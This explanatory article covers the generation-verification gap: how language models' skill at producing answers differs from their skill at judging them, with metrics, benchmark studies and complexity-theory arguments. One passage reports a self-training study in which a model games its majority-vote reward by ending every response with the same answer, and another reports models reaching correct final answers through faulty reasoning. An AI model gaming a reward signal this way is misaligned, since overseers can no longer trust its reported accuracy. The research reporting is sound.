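# The generation-verification gap: when language models produce technical answers that neither they nor their users can reliably check

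## What the gap is

The generation-verification gap is a mismatch between a language model's ability to produce correct answers and its ability to tell whether a proposed answer is correct. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Systems like ChatGPT use language models further trained to follow instructions, and people now bring them proofs, computer programs and engineering calculations. A model can write solutions to such problems and judge whether a proposed solution is correct, but skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other.

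The mismatch matters most where nobody has a trusted answer to compare with. The Erdős problems database, a website of mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, already holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) thinks many are likely to be correct. But for a substantial number, no expert has yet volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it, and in several cases the people who submitted it have said they are not qualified to do so.

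### Producing candidates and judging them

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, so the answers barely vary. At a higher temperature, asking the same question ten times can produce ten different solutions, because an early choice, such as how to set up an equation, affects everything that follows.

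Each complete solution is a *candidate*. Researchers often collect many candidates for each problem. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew 64 per problem from each model they tested, and in *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew 128. The *solve rate* is the share of single attempts that are correct. *Coverage* is the chance that at least one candidate in the batch is correct, and it can be much higher than the solve rate because a single correct candidate is enough. High coverage is of little use unless someone or something can identify the correct candidate.

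The *verifier* is whatever judges the candidate answers. It may be a person, a program that runs tests, a language model, or a proof checker such as Lean, which examines every step of a proof written in a formal language. To use a language model as the verifier, one puts the problem and one candidate into a prompt and asks whether the candidate is correct. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the model writes out its reasoning and then ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect", without seeing the true answer. Song and colleagues also read off the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct", asked for a score from 1 to 10, and ran knockout tournaments in which the model compared candidates two at a time.

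A model can judge its own candidates, with only the prompt changed (*self-verification*), or another model's (*cross-verification*). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) further divides cross-verification by whether the two models come from the same family, such as a large and a small version of Llama 3, or from different families.

To measure how well a model solves or judges, researchers need an *answer key*, a trusted record of the correct answers. They compare the candidates with the key to score solving, and the verdicts with the key to score judging. A verifier can reject correct candidates or accept wrong ones, so judging needs at least two numbers. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the *false positive rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A verifier that accepts everything has a perfect true positive rate,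 but its verdicts don't help separate correct candidates from wrong ones. Someone who sees only the accepted candidates will care most about *precision*, the share of those that are correct.

Verifying a solution requires a *specification*, a statement of what a correct solution must satisfy. The specification for a sum is obvious, but for software it may be a page of imprecise prose. A verifier can then misjudge a program by misreading the requirements, even if it understands every line of the code.

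### Three quantities under one name

"Generation-verification gap" sounds like the name of one measurement. Researchers use it for three.

*Filtering gain* is the rise in accuracy from discarding the candidates that the verifier rejects, and it is the gap that Song and colleagues define. The *selection gap* is the difference between coverage and the share of problems on which the verifier picks a correct candidate. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses "generation-verification gap" in this second sense. The *solve-judge difference* compares a model's accuracy at solving problems with its accuracy at judging solutions to the same problems. For example, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) pairs the question "What is the capital of France?" with "Is Paris the capital of France?"

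A positive filtering gain is good, because it means that the verdicts carry information and checking helps, but a large selection gap is bad, because it means that the verifier failed to find correct answers the model produced. Song and colleagues can therefore treat a bigger filtering gain as a sign that a model has room to improve itself, without contradicting Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who work to make the selection gap smaller.

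Whether a model checks answers better than it generates them can depend on which quantity is measured, even for the same model on the same problems. For example, a model might produce a hundred candidate answers to each problem, nearly always including a correct one, and judge them somewhat better than chance. Discarding the candidates it rejects raises the average quality of the rest, so it can be said to check better than it generates. Yet on many problems the candidate it ranks highest is wrong even though a correct one was available, so it can also be said to generate better than it checks.

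Models can be better or worse at judging answers than at producing them. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and found that the models could recognize a fact as true before they could supply it. In mathematics, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to solve problems better did not make it correspondingly better at judging its own solutions, and it describes models as strong at generating and weak at checking themselves. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models could judge whether a single item belonged to a set of acceptable answers much better than they could write out the whole set in one go.

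These results can be reconciled because the tasks differ so much. Recognizing a name takes one act of recall, checking a long solution requires following every step, and listing all acceptable answers requires knowing when to stop. Davidson and colleagues similarly complain that the literature refers to "the" gap in recall, reasoning, programming and matters of taste without a shared vocabulary for telling these apart. Scores for judging and solving are also hard to compare directly. If half the candidate answers are correct, random guesses about which ones are correct will be right about half the time, whereas a blind guess at an open question is almost never right. A higher score for judging than for solving may therefore mean very little until we subtract the score expected from guessing.

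### Unfamiliar to whom?

People often say that language models are least trustworthy on unfamiliar subjects. The phrase hides two separate conditions.

A subject is unfamiliar *to the model* when its training data included little about it. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave leading models the same 80 programming problems in common programming languages and in five obscure ones. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but no model got above about 11% in the obscure languages, under any style of prompting. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Sharma and Chopra counted 11 projects labelled with the name of one obscure language, Shakespeare, against 684,596 for Python. Scarcity of training text is probably not the whole cause of the low scores, because the inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose. Shakespeare programs, for example,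 read like the dialogue of a play. Still, the problems required the same algorithms in every language, and the models knew those algorithms.

A subject is unfamiliar *to the user* when the user lacks the knowledge to check the answer, regardless of how much the model was trained on it. A model may have been trained on ten thousand worked examples of a calculation that its user cannot follow, or on very little about a subject that its user has spent a career on. The subject can be familiar or unfamiliar to each of them, which gives four possible situations.

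When a professional programmer asks a model for a short Python routine that compresses repeated characters, the task is familiar to both. The model is very likely to get it right, and the programmer can read and run the code, so they will probably find any mistake the same day.

**Problems familiar to the model but not to the user.** A first-year engineering student asks for the forces in a truss, a framework of straight bars like those that hold up roofs and bridges. The calculation is routine. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 such problems, and they solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of them. A wrong solution from the weakest model may look just like a right one from the strongest, and beginners are the least able to notice an error stated with confidence. Yet at the end of one introductory course at Boston University, 84.2% of the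 students surveyed agreed that they could tell whether an AI-generated solution to a mechanics problem was correct. The survey did not test whether they could.

A problem can be unfamiliar to the model but familiar to the user, as when a mathematician asks for a proof of a result that has never appeared in print. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) formally tested this case with ten research problems whose solutions the contributors had found but not published. Four AI systems, using models publicly available in May 2026, produced 39 solutions, which about thirty specialists refereed. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions. The referees also repeatedly found solutions that treated the routine parts in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest step, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed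 result. Specialists know which step is hardest and check it first, but few other readers would know to do this.

The systems did best on problems that resembled published work. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had already published for a similar question.

A problem can be unfamiliar to both the model and its user. In April 2026 Liam Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem that had been open for some 60 years. No solution existed for the model to have learned, and Price did not know the problem's history. He told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*) that the model "came up with what looked like a right solution." The solution was right, but Price could not have established that alone. He sent it to an undergraduate collaborator, who alerted experts.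 One of them, Jared Duker Lichtman, said the raw output was so poor that an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant.

Price's case should be treated with caution because it is a success, and magazines do not report on amateurs whose plausible proofs turned out to be wrong. The unexamined submissions that Tao describes are more typical. A user in this position usually has something that looks like a solution, cannot tell whether it is correct, and is waiting for an expert to take an interest.

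### How the idea developed

The belief that checking an answer is easier than producing one is older than language models. Finding the prime factors of a large number can be extremely laborious, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. In 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI applied this idea to language models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They used school arithmetic problems that a bright middle-school student could solve but that the models of the time often got wrong. They trained a second model as a verifier, explaining that verification is generally simpler than generation. The verifier learned from a hundred attempted solutions to each problem, each marked correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. For a new problem, the first model wrote a hundred candidate solutions and the verifier chose the one it scored highest.

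The improvement was about as large as Cobbe and colleagues would have expected from a model thirty times the size. This strongly supported generating many answers and then choosing among them, but it was weaker evidence that the verifier understood the solutions. A verifier much smaller than the model it judged still worked well, and the researchers suspected that it often relied on rough cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

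A year later, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, asked whether a model can tell when its own output is poor and explain the flaw to a person. They expected some success, since "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them." Their models could usually pick out the better of their own answers, except on tasks they could not do at all. When summarizing text, however, the models detected more flaws than they could explain, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An explanation would help a user who cannot check an answer unaided much more than a verdict alone.

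Researchers soon took the opposite view. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) showed that even the best models of the day sometimes gave an answer and then rejected it when asked about it. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) went further and proposed that such inconsistency results from how models learn. They argued that because training teaches a model to reproduce what experts write, it can learn to write like an expert without the understanding a human would need first. They opened with the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand," and hypothesized that a model's ability to create something does not show that it understands it.

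Cobbe's claim that checking an answer is easier than writing one doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of West and colleagues, who compared models with people. They claim that a model understands less than a human who could produce work of the same quality. A model might fall well short of that human and still judge answers better than it writes them. But the paradox does undermine the habit of taking a fluent, expert-looking solution as evidence that its author could also spot a mistake in it, a habit that serves people well with one another.

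Three questions remain. Why can a model sometimes produce an answer it cannot judge, or judge an answer it could not produce? How can anyone measure the two abilities separately, when a single score easily mixes them? And where neither the model nor its user can check reliably, does this limit the work that people can safely hand over, or can they rely on tests, proofs and other people instead?

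## How producing and judging answers are measured separately

Measuring the two abilities separately requires one set of scores for the candidate answers, another for the verdicts on them, and a third for what a person gets by combining the two. To illustrate all three, suppose a model attempts a set of problems, and each attempt has a 60% chance of being right. A verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

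### Scoring the candidates

The solve rate, written p below, is 60%. Papers often call it pass@1, and they call coverage pass@k, where k is the number of candidates per problem. If the attempts at a problem are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Eight attempts all fail with probability 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, which makes coverage 99.9%.

That figure assumes the same 60% chance on every problem. Suppose instead that the model always solves six problems in ten and never solves the other four. Its solve rate is still 60%, but its coverage is also 60%, however many candidates it writes. Real problem sets fall somewhere in between, so researchers estimate coverage one problem at a time. They draw n candidates, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible batches of size k would contain at least one of those:

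pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) traces the measure and an unbiased way of estimating it to 2021 work on code generation by Mark Chen and colleagues.

### Scoring the verdicts

Out of 100 typical candidates in the example, 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. The verifier accepts 54 of the correct ones and 24 of the wrong ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 54/60, or 90%, and its false positive rate (FPR) is 24/40, or 60%. Raw accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (54 + 16)/100, or 70%. Balanced accuracy gives the correct and the wrong candidates equal weight, whatever their numbers:

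balanced accuracy = (TPR + (1 − FPR)) / 2 = (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 65%

A closely related score, Youden's J, is TPR − FPR, which is 0.30 here. It equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. A verifier that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin has an expected J of zero.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues argue in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) that these two scores are the right ones for choosing a judge. In one of their cases, two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher raw accuracy (90% to 85%) because harmless responses account for nearly all of that score, but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). J also determines how much of the true difference between two models a judge will show. If one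 model's true solve rate is ten points higher than another's, a judge with a J of 0.30 will show a difference of only three points.

Their argument is about comparing models, and someone acting on individual verdicts may reasonably want a different measure. Of the violations judge B reported, 41% were real, compared with 32% for judge A.

The choice of score can change how current models rank. On the ten true-or-false tasks in *Grounding Generative Verification in 3D Content* (2026), Gemini-3.8-Flash has higher raw accuracy than GPT-6 Astra (73.1% against 71.5%), but Astra has higher balanced accuracy averaged over the tasks (69.4% against 68.4%). Astra accepted 89.0% of the true items but rejected only 61.0% of the false ones, while Gemini's two rates were almost equal.

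Papers differ in what they mean by "positive". *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) uses "false negative" for a flawed proof that the verifier accepts, which most other papers call a false positive. This makes sense if the verifier's job is to detect errors, but it can make a verifier sound better than it is. For example, *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) reports a judge with 96.5% recall and 84.0% precision at finding errors. The same judge flagged 35.6% of the correct candidates as wrong, so its true positive rate in this report's terms was only 64.4%.

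### Scoring the two together

Precision depends on the solve rate as well as on the verifier:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR) = 0.54 / 0.78 = 69.2%

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* defines *verifier gain* as precision minus solve rate, in this case 9.2 points. This is the improvement from generating new candidates until the verifier accepts one, however many tries that takes. To test the formula, Lu and colleagues paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as verifiers and allowed up to ten tries. The predicted gains matched the measured ones more closely at ten tries than at three, as expected if the formula describes the gain with unlimited tries.

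Song and colleagues define their generation-verification gap more generally, as the average quality of the candidates after reweighting by the verifier's scores, minus the average quality before. If the reweighting simply drops rejected candidates and quality means right or wrong, this is the filtering gain, again 9.2 points. A little algebra shows what drives it:

filtering gain = p × (1 − p) × (TPR − FPR) / (share of candidates accepted)

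The gain is positive whenever J is positive. It shrinks toward zero when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, because filtering then has few wrong answers to remove or few right ones to keep. Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest possible gain and then averages over problems. In the example, the gain is 9.2 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is 23%.

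These two definitions of gain can give different results on the same data, because Song and colleagues filter within each problem, whereas verifier gain pools the accepted candidates from all problems. Suppose a model gets one problem right 90% of the time and another right 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts every candidate for the first and rejects every candidate for the second. Pooled accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, although the verifier has never told a right answer from a wrong answer to the same problem. The gain within each problem is zero if, like Zhou and colleagues, we use the unfiltered solve rate when the verifier rejects everything. Knowing which problems are hard is useful to someone who can decline to use an answer, but it doesn't help anyone find the right answer to a hard problem. Pooling may also overstate how well verifiers of 3D content perform. Astra's two overall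 rates average 75.0%, compared with 69.4% when each task is scored separately.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compute the selection gap as

selection gap = pass@k − success rate

where the success rate is the share of problems on which the chosen candidate is correct. The verifier in the example gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so suppose that the user picks at random among the accepted candidates. The pick is right 69.2% of the time, and the selection gap is 99.9 − 69.2, or 30.7 points. The same verifier has added 9.2 points and missed another 30.7.

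*Blind Spots* (2026) combines both facts in one number, the share of the difference between random choice and perfect choice that a verifier recovers. In the example, this is 9.2 out of 39.9 points, or 23%. In the paper, each model scored the same 32 attempts at each command-line task, all written by the small model Qwen3.5-9B. On one benchmark, the large model GLM-5.2 recovered 65% of the difference, and the small models recovered 41% to 45%.

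### Why the raw scores cannot be compared

In the running example the verifier's balanced accuracy is 65% and the model's solve rate is 60%. It would be easy to report that judging is the stronger skill, but guessing alone earns 50% on a yes-or-no judgment. The usual correction is

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0.30 for judging and about 0.60 for solving, where chance is close to zero, so the order reverses.

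Davidson and colleagues use a stricter correction, subtracting the accuracy of the best blind strategy, which is to always give whichever verdict is right more often. If 10% of the candidates are wrong, a verifier must exceed 90% accuracy to score above zero. In the example, 60% of the candidates are correct, so the verifier's raw accuracy of 70% gives a corrected score of 10 percentage points.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) recommends another correction, Scott's π, which compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected from how often they give each verdict. Collot and colleagues object that π was designed for raters of equal standing, when nobody knows the truth, and that it too changes with the mix of candidates. The objection holds up in the example below, where the verifier always accepts 90% of correct candidates and 60% of wrong ones, and only the solve rate varies.

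| Solve rate | Precision | Filtering gain | Relative gap | Raw accuracy | Scott's π | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 points | 5% | 45.0% | −0.19 | 65% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 9.2 points | 23% | 70.0% | 0.30 | 65% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points | 32% | 87.5% | 0.17 | 65% |

At a solve rate of 95%, accepting every answer would give a raw accuracy of 95%, so under the correction of Davidson and colleagues this verifier scores worse than accepting everything. Yet filtering with it still raises accuracy by 1.6 points. The two scores differ because filtering gain doesn't penalize a verifier for rejecting correct candidates. That is reasonable if another candidate costs a few cents, but not if each one takes a day of computing or if correct ones are rare.

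Balanced accuracy stays fixed in the table only because the two error rates do. In real use, these rates depend heavily on which model's solutions the verifier is checking. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch, so when each model judges its own work, the strongest solver has the hardest solutions to judge. A model could improve at solving, make subtler mistakes and seem to have become worse at judging, even if it judges a fixed set of solutions as well as before.

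Researchers who write the wrong candidate answers themselves can make the test almost as easy as they like. Davidson and colleagues point out that a verifier can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London." *Judging the Judges* similarly found that models detect completely wrong answers better than partly wrong ones. A judging score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the errors in the test.

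A model's measured accuracy as a verifier also depends on the prompt. Naik and colleagues gave six models the same expert-graded proofs with three different prompts. Averaged over prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the weakest verifier to 87.7% for the best. But one prompt, which required a strict step-by-step check, lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly by making it reject correct proofs. The wording of a prompt can therefore affect balanced accuracy more than the choice of model does.

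More reasoning effort made verdicts more repeatable in the same experiments, so a comparison is uneven if the solver answers briefly and the judge can reason at length. Judging many candidates also takes many calls to a model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that beating a simple majority vote among the candidates can take 10 to 128 times as much computing per question. Some apparent skill at judging may therefore come from using more computing.

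A judge's performance also depends on whether it can see the correct answer. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the better of two responses. When the prompt included the correct answer, models of quite different ability all reached about 95% accuracy. That is a good result for automated grading, but it mostly measures whether a model can match a response to a reference, so a user with no reference cannot expect the same performance.

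Averages can also hide differences on individual questions. A model might solve 70% of a set and judge answers correctly on 70% of it, but not on the same questions. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives examples of GPT-4 misjudging its own correct answers and correctly judging answers to questions it had failed. Sun and colleagues measured the first mismatch as the probability that a model makes a wrong judgment on a problem it can solve, which ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across models. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the models at the upper end were closer to guessing than to perfect judgment.

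West and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a model's judging scores with those expected of people who produce equally good work. This comparison doesn't show whether the model judges better than it solves.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All these scores depend on labeling each candidate as correct or incorrect, and in mathematics the label is usually based on the final answer alone. Song and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both use this method. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a flawed solution can end in a correct answer, and that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it.

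*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples of models reaching correct final answers through faulty reasoning. One problem asks for m + n, where the correct values are 9 and 20. A faulty method gives 7 and 22, which also add up to 29. In another case, the model writes a wrong equation whose solution is x = −827, then states the correct x = 73 on the next line. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that Olympiad solutions that end in a final answer rely more often than others on trial and error or on checking a few examples in place of a proof. It therefore reports the usual accuracy and, among solutions with correct final answers, the share that are fully correct.

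Researchers disagree about whether the gap between right answers and sound reasoning shrinks as models improve. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Nguyen and colleagues that the gap widened as models grew, but its own tests showed the gap shrinking in the best and largest models.

Labels based on final answers penalize verifiers for judging carefully. The verifier in the example rejected 6 of the 60 candidates with correct answers. Suppose an expert finds that those six used faulty arguments, while the other 54 are sound. With the same verdicts, the verifier has now accepted every sound solution and rejected 22 of the 46 unsound ones. Its balanced accuracy rises from 65% to 74%, and its filtering gain rises from 9.2 to 15.2 points.

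### A fair comparison, step by step

No single study controls for everything above, but between them they suggest a workable design.

1. Choose problems whose answers come from somewhere other than the models under test, and use the same problems for solving and judging. Decide in advance whether "correct" means a correct final answer or a sound argument.

2. Have several models write many candidates for each problem, and record each model's solve rate before discarding anything.

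3. Label the candidates and build a judging set with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones for each problem. Zhou and colleagues kept 8 of 64 candidates, 4 correct and 4 wrong where possible. On very hard and very easy problems there were too few of one kind, so they took all of those and filled up with the other. Results for such problems need separate reporting, since the balance fails exactly where judging may be hardest.

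4. Give every verifier the same candidates, without the answer. Chen and colleagues, who otherwise had models judge their own work, also tested all of them on solutions from one outside model.

5. Equalize the effort. Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens for each solution and each judgment. A limit per call does not equalize the total, however, so the experiment also needs a baseline that spends the judging budget on more candidates and takes the most common answer.

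6. Try several prompts and repeat each judgment. Naik and colleagues asked for every verdict three times and reported how often all three agreed.

7. Report the true and false positive rates separately, then compare chance-corrected scores for solving and judging.

Precision has to be calculated last, because a balanced judging set distorts it. The example verifier would have a precision of 60% on a balanced set, but 69.2% on the candidates that users would see. Evaluators can correct this by measuring the two error rates on the balanced set and putting them into the precision formula with the natural solve rate.

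Even a chance-corrected comparison of solving and judging holds only for the candidate answers used in the study. If every wrong answer of "London" were replaced with "Banana", the judging score would rise because the wrong answers would be easier to reject, while the solving score would stay the same.

### When a model supplies the answer key

Labels are expensive, but using a strong model to provide them can distort the measurements. In the extreme case, the verifier in the example labels the candidates itself. The solve rate then appears to be 78%, the share it accepts, while its true positive rate becomes 100% and its false positive rate zero. A different model would give less absurd results, but its labels would still count errors as correct wherever it shared the verifier's misconceptions.

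Milder versions are common, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one in its own data. Human experts scored 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39. Most of the reported "agreement with ground truth" is therefore agreement with a model's labels. Using a model to check whether an answer matches a known correct one, as Davidson and colleagues did, is much safer because the model doesn't supply the correct answer.

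In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, with nothing outside the model to correct those labels. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on correct answers. On one set of problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while agreement with the majority rose sharply until it was nearly perfect. The model had learned to end its responses with the same answer almost regardless of the question.

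A model's labels are still useful to someone who knows how often they are wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's true and false positive rates on a small set with trusted labels, and then uses them to correct its verdicts on a much larger set. The standard correction is

true solve rate = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the example this gives (0.78 − 0.60)/0.30, which recovers the 60% solve rate. Because the method divides by J, small errors in the judge's measured error rates can cause large errors in the estimate when the judge is weak. If the false positive rate measured on the small set had been 55% instead of 60%, the estimated solve rate would have been 66%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce such errors by estimating all three quantities together and confining the judge's error rates to a plausible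 range. The small set must also resemble the large one, since a judge's error rates may differ between one model's candidates and another's.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that this saves a limited number of trusted labels when evaluating the newest models. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best correction can at most halve the number of trusted labels needed.

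Some judgments of correctness must come from outside sources, such as expert graders or published answer keys. Experts graded the proofs that Naik and colleagues used, mostly on a scale from 0 to 7. On that scale, Naik and colleagues counted only full marks as correct, but they also tried a cutoff that admitted a 6. Expert grading covers reasoning as well as answers, but it is slow and costly. Published keys also contain mistakes. The audit in *Falsification-Based Verification* found that the official solution and official answer contradicted each other in 18 of 207 problems in one optimization benchmark.

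Researchers can also construct problems whose answers they control. Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for an imaginary disease, so that they knew exactly what the model had learned and when. Lu and colleagues generated Sudoku grids, logic formulas and matrix products, which a short program can check. The resulting labels are about as reliable as possible, but real engineering or research problems rarely have such clear rules, so a verifier's score on Sudoku may not predict how well it judges a bridge calculation.

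Finally, researchers can ask questions that nobody can answer yet. A model can predict a stock's closing price tomorrow or the result of an experiment under way, and another model can judge the prediction before the outcome is known. The answer can't have leaked into the training data, and no model has to supply the correct answer. But a lucky guess still counts as correct, and if a question takes years to settle, the tested models will be out of use by then.

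## When checking an answer is easier than finding one

The usual reason to expect checking to be easier than solving comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. The theory's precise version of this idea covers fewer problems than people often assume.

### Short certificates

To solve a Sudoku puzzle, a player fills the blanks in a grid so that no number repeats in any row, column or box. There are 9⁵¹ ways, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸, to fill 51 blanks in a standard 9 × 9 grid. Good methods skip nearly all of these, but they can still become extremely slow as the grids get larger. To check a completed grid, the player only has to look for repeats in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes and compare the grid with the numbers printed in the puzzle.

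The completed grid is a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that lets someone confirm an answer quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check. "Quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Can this puzzle be solved?" is in NP, and so is "Does this number have a factor below one million?", where the factor is the certificate. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve.

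*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any verifier can also serve as a solver, because one can propose candidates and test each until one passes. The gap between solving and checking is then the computation the search requires. An answer that passes an exact check is correct, but searching with an approximate verifier only raises the expected quality of the answer and doesn't guarantee that it is correct. For example, suppose one candidate in a thousand is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate and 1% of the wrong ones. From 100,000 candidates it will accept 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers will be correct.

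Problems in NP are guaranteed to have certificates only for "yes" answers. If someone claims that a very large Sudoku puzzle has *no* solution, there may be no short way to confirm it. Engineers often need claims of this kind, such as that no input will crash a program or that no permitted load will break a beam. The opposite claims are much easier to support, since a single crashing input proves that a program can crash.

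### How far the intuition extends

By definition, NP consists of problems whose answers are easy to check, so finding that checking is easier than solving in NP is unsurprising and tells us little about other problems. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

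This comparison is a little unfair to the checker, because the writer chooses the program and the checker has to work with that choice. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on formal grammars, treats this freedom to choose as the real difference between the two tasks. Applying a grammar's rules at random produces a grammatical sentence with almost no effort, whereas a parser, a program that works out a sentence's structure, must handle whatever sentence it receives. But random sentences are useless, and writing one that expresses a particular meaning in a particular form can be as hard as parsing, or harder.

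Checkers can also often reject an answer because it is too hard to check. A customer who asks for a program that stops, and can't tell whether the one they receive does, can ask for one that obviously stops. If a question has a single correct answer, checking never needs to be harder than solving, because the checker can solve the problem and compare the answers. But this doesn't help a user who asked a model because they could not solve the problem themselves.

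Working experience supports the intuition better than complexity theory does. Researchers can recognize a good paper more easily than they can write one. A buyer can measure a graphics chip's speed without knowing how to design the chip. Checking quantum mechanics against experiments is far easier than inventing it was. Software is usually easier to evaluate than to write, at least for someone who can run it, read its tests and ask the author questions.

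These examples show that people can easily check whether something works in the cases they try, but they are weaker evidence that people can easily check whether it has any serious fault. Buyers of Intel's Pentium processor, launched in 1993, could easily confirm that it was fast. But it also had a flaw that affected, by Intel's estimate, about one random division in nine billion, and it was on sale for more than a year before the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced some wrong results to the chip. After that, anyone could confirm the flaw in seconds by dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, which should give 1.3338 but gave 1.3337 on the faulty chips.

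A fault that is very hard to find can be very easy to confirm once someone points it out. This helps people who want to delegate work to AI, because another person or model can look for the fault and the user only has to follow the explanation. However, the faults we know about are mostly ones that somebody found and could explain, so the ease of confirming them is weak evidence about how many convincing wrong answers nobody has noticed.

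How much checking is enough also depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it partly because a reviewer can miss some errors without disaster. A reasonable chance of catching each mistake is enough for much delegated work, but not for a bridge or a medical device.

The everyday comparison also assumes a human author, who may spend months on a paper that a reviewer reads in days. A model can write a proof much faster, but a specialist still needs as long as before to check it. Checking can therefore take longer than the model took to write the proof, even when a person would find it easier to check the proof than to invent it. The unexamined proofs in the Erdős database suggest that checking is already the slower step there.

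### One working path, or no error anywhere

A solver needs to find only one solution, such as a factor, a legal grid or a proof. Someone checking a long proof has to rule out an error at every step, because a single bad step can invalidate it.

A small calculation shows how quickly this becomes difficult. Suppose that each step of an argument has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The checker notices 80% of wrong steps, never objects to a sound one, and accepts the argument if it finds no error. Each step then has a 98% chance of being sound and a 0.4% chance of being wrong but slipping through. For an argument of n steps,

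share of accepted arguments that contain an error = 1 − (0.98 / 0.984)ⁿ

| Steps | Arguments with no error | Arguments accepted | Accepted arguments that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 98.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 44.6% | 18.4% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 4.0% | 55.7% |

The checker is equally skilled in every row, but by 200 steps most of the arguments it accepts are flawed.

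Long arguments are hard for the solver too, as the second column shows, but the solver can try again. In ten attempts at a 100-step argument, it will produce at least one sound argument 76% of the time. Extra attempts don't improve the checker's precision, so a third of the arguments it accepts will still contain an error.

If a second checker independently caught 80% of the errors that the first one missed, the share of accepted 100-step arguments that are flawed would fall from 33.5% to about 8%. The improvement would be smaller if both checkers tended to miss the same errors.

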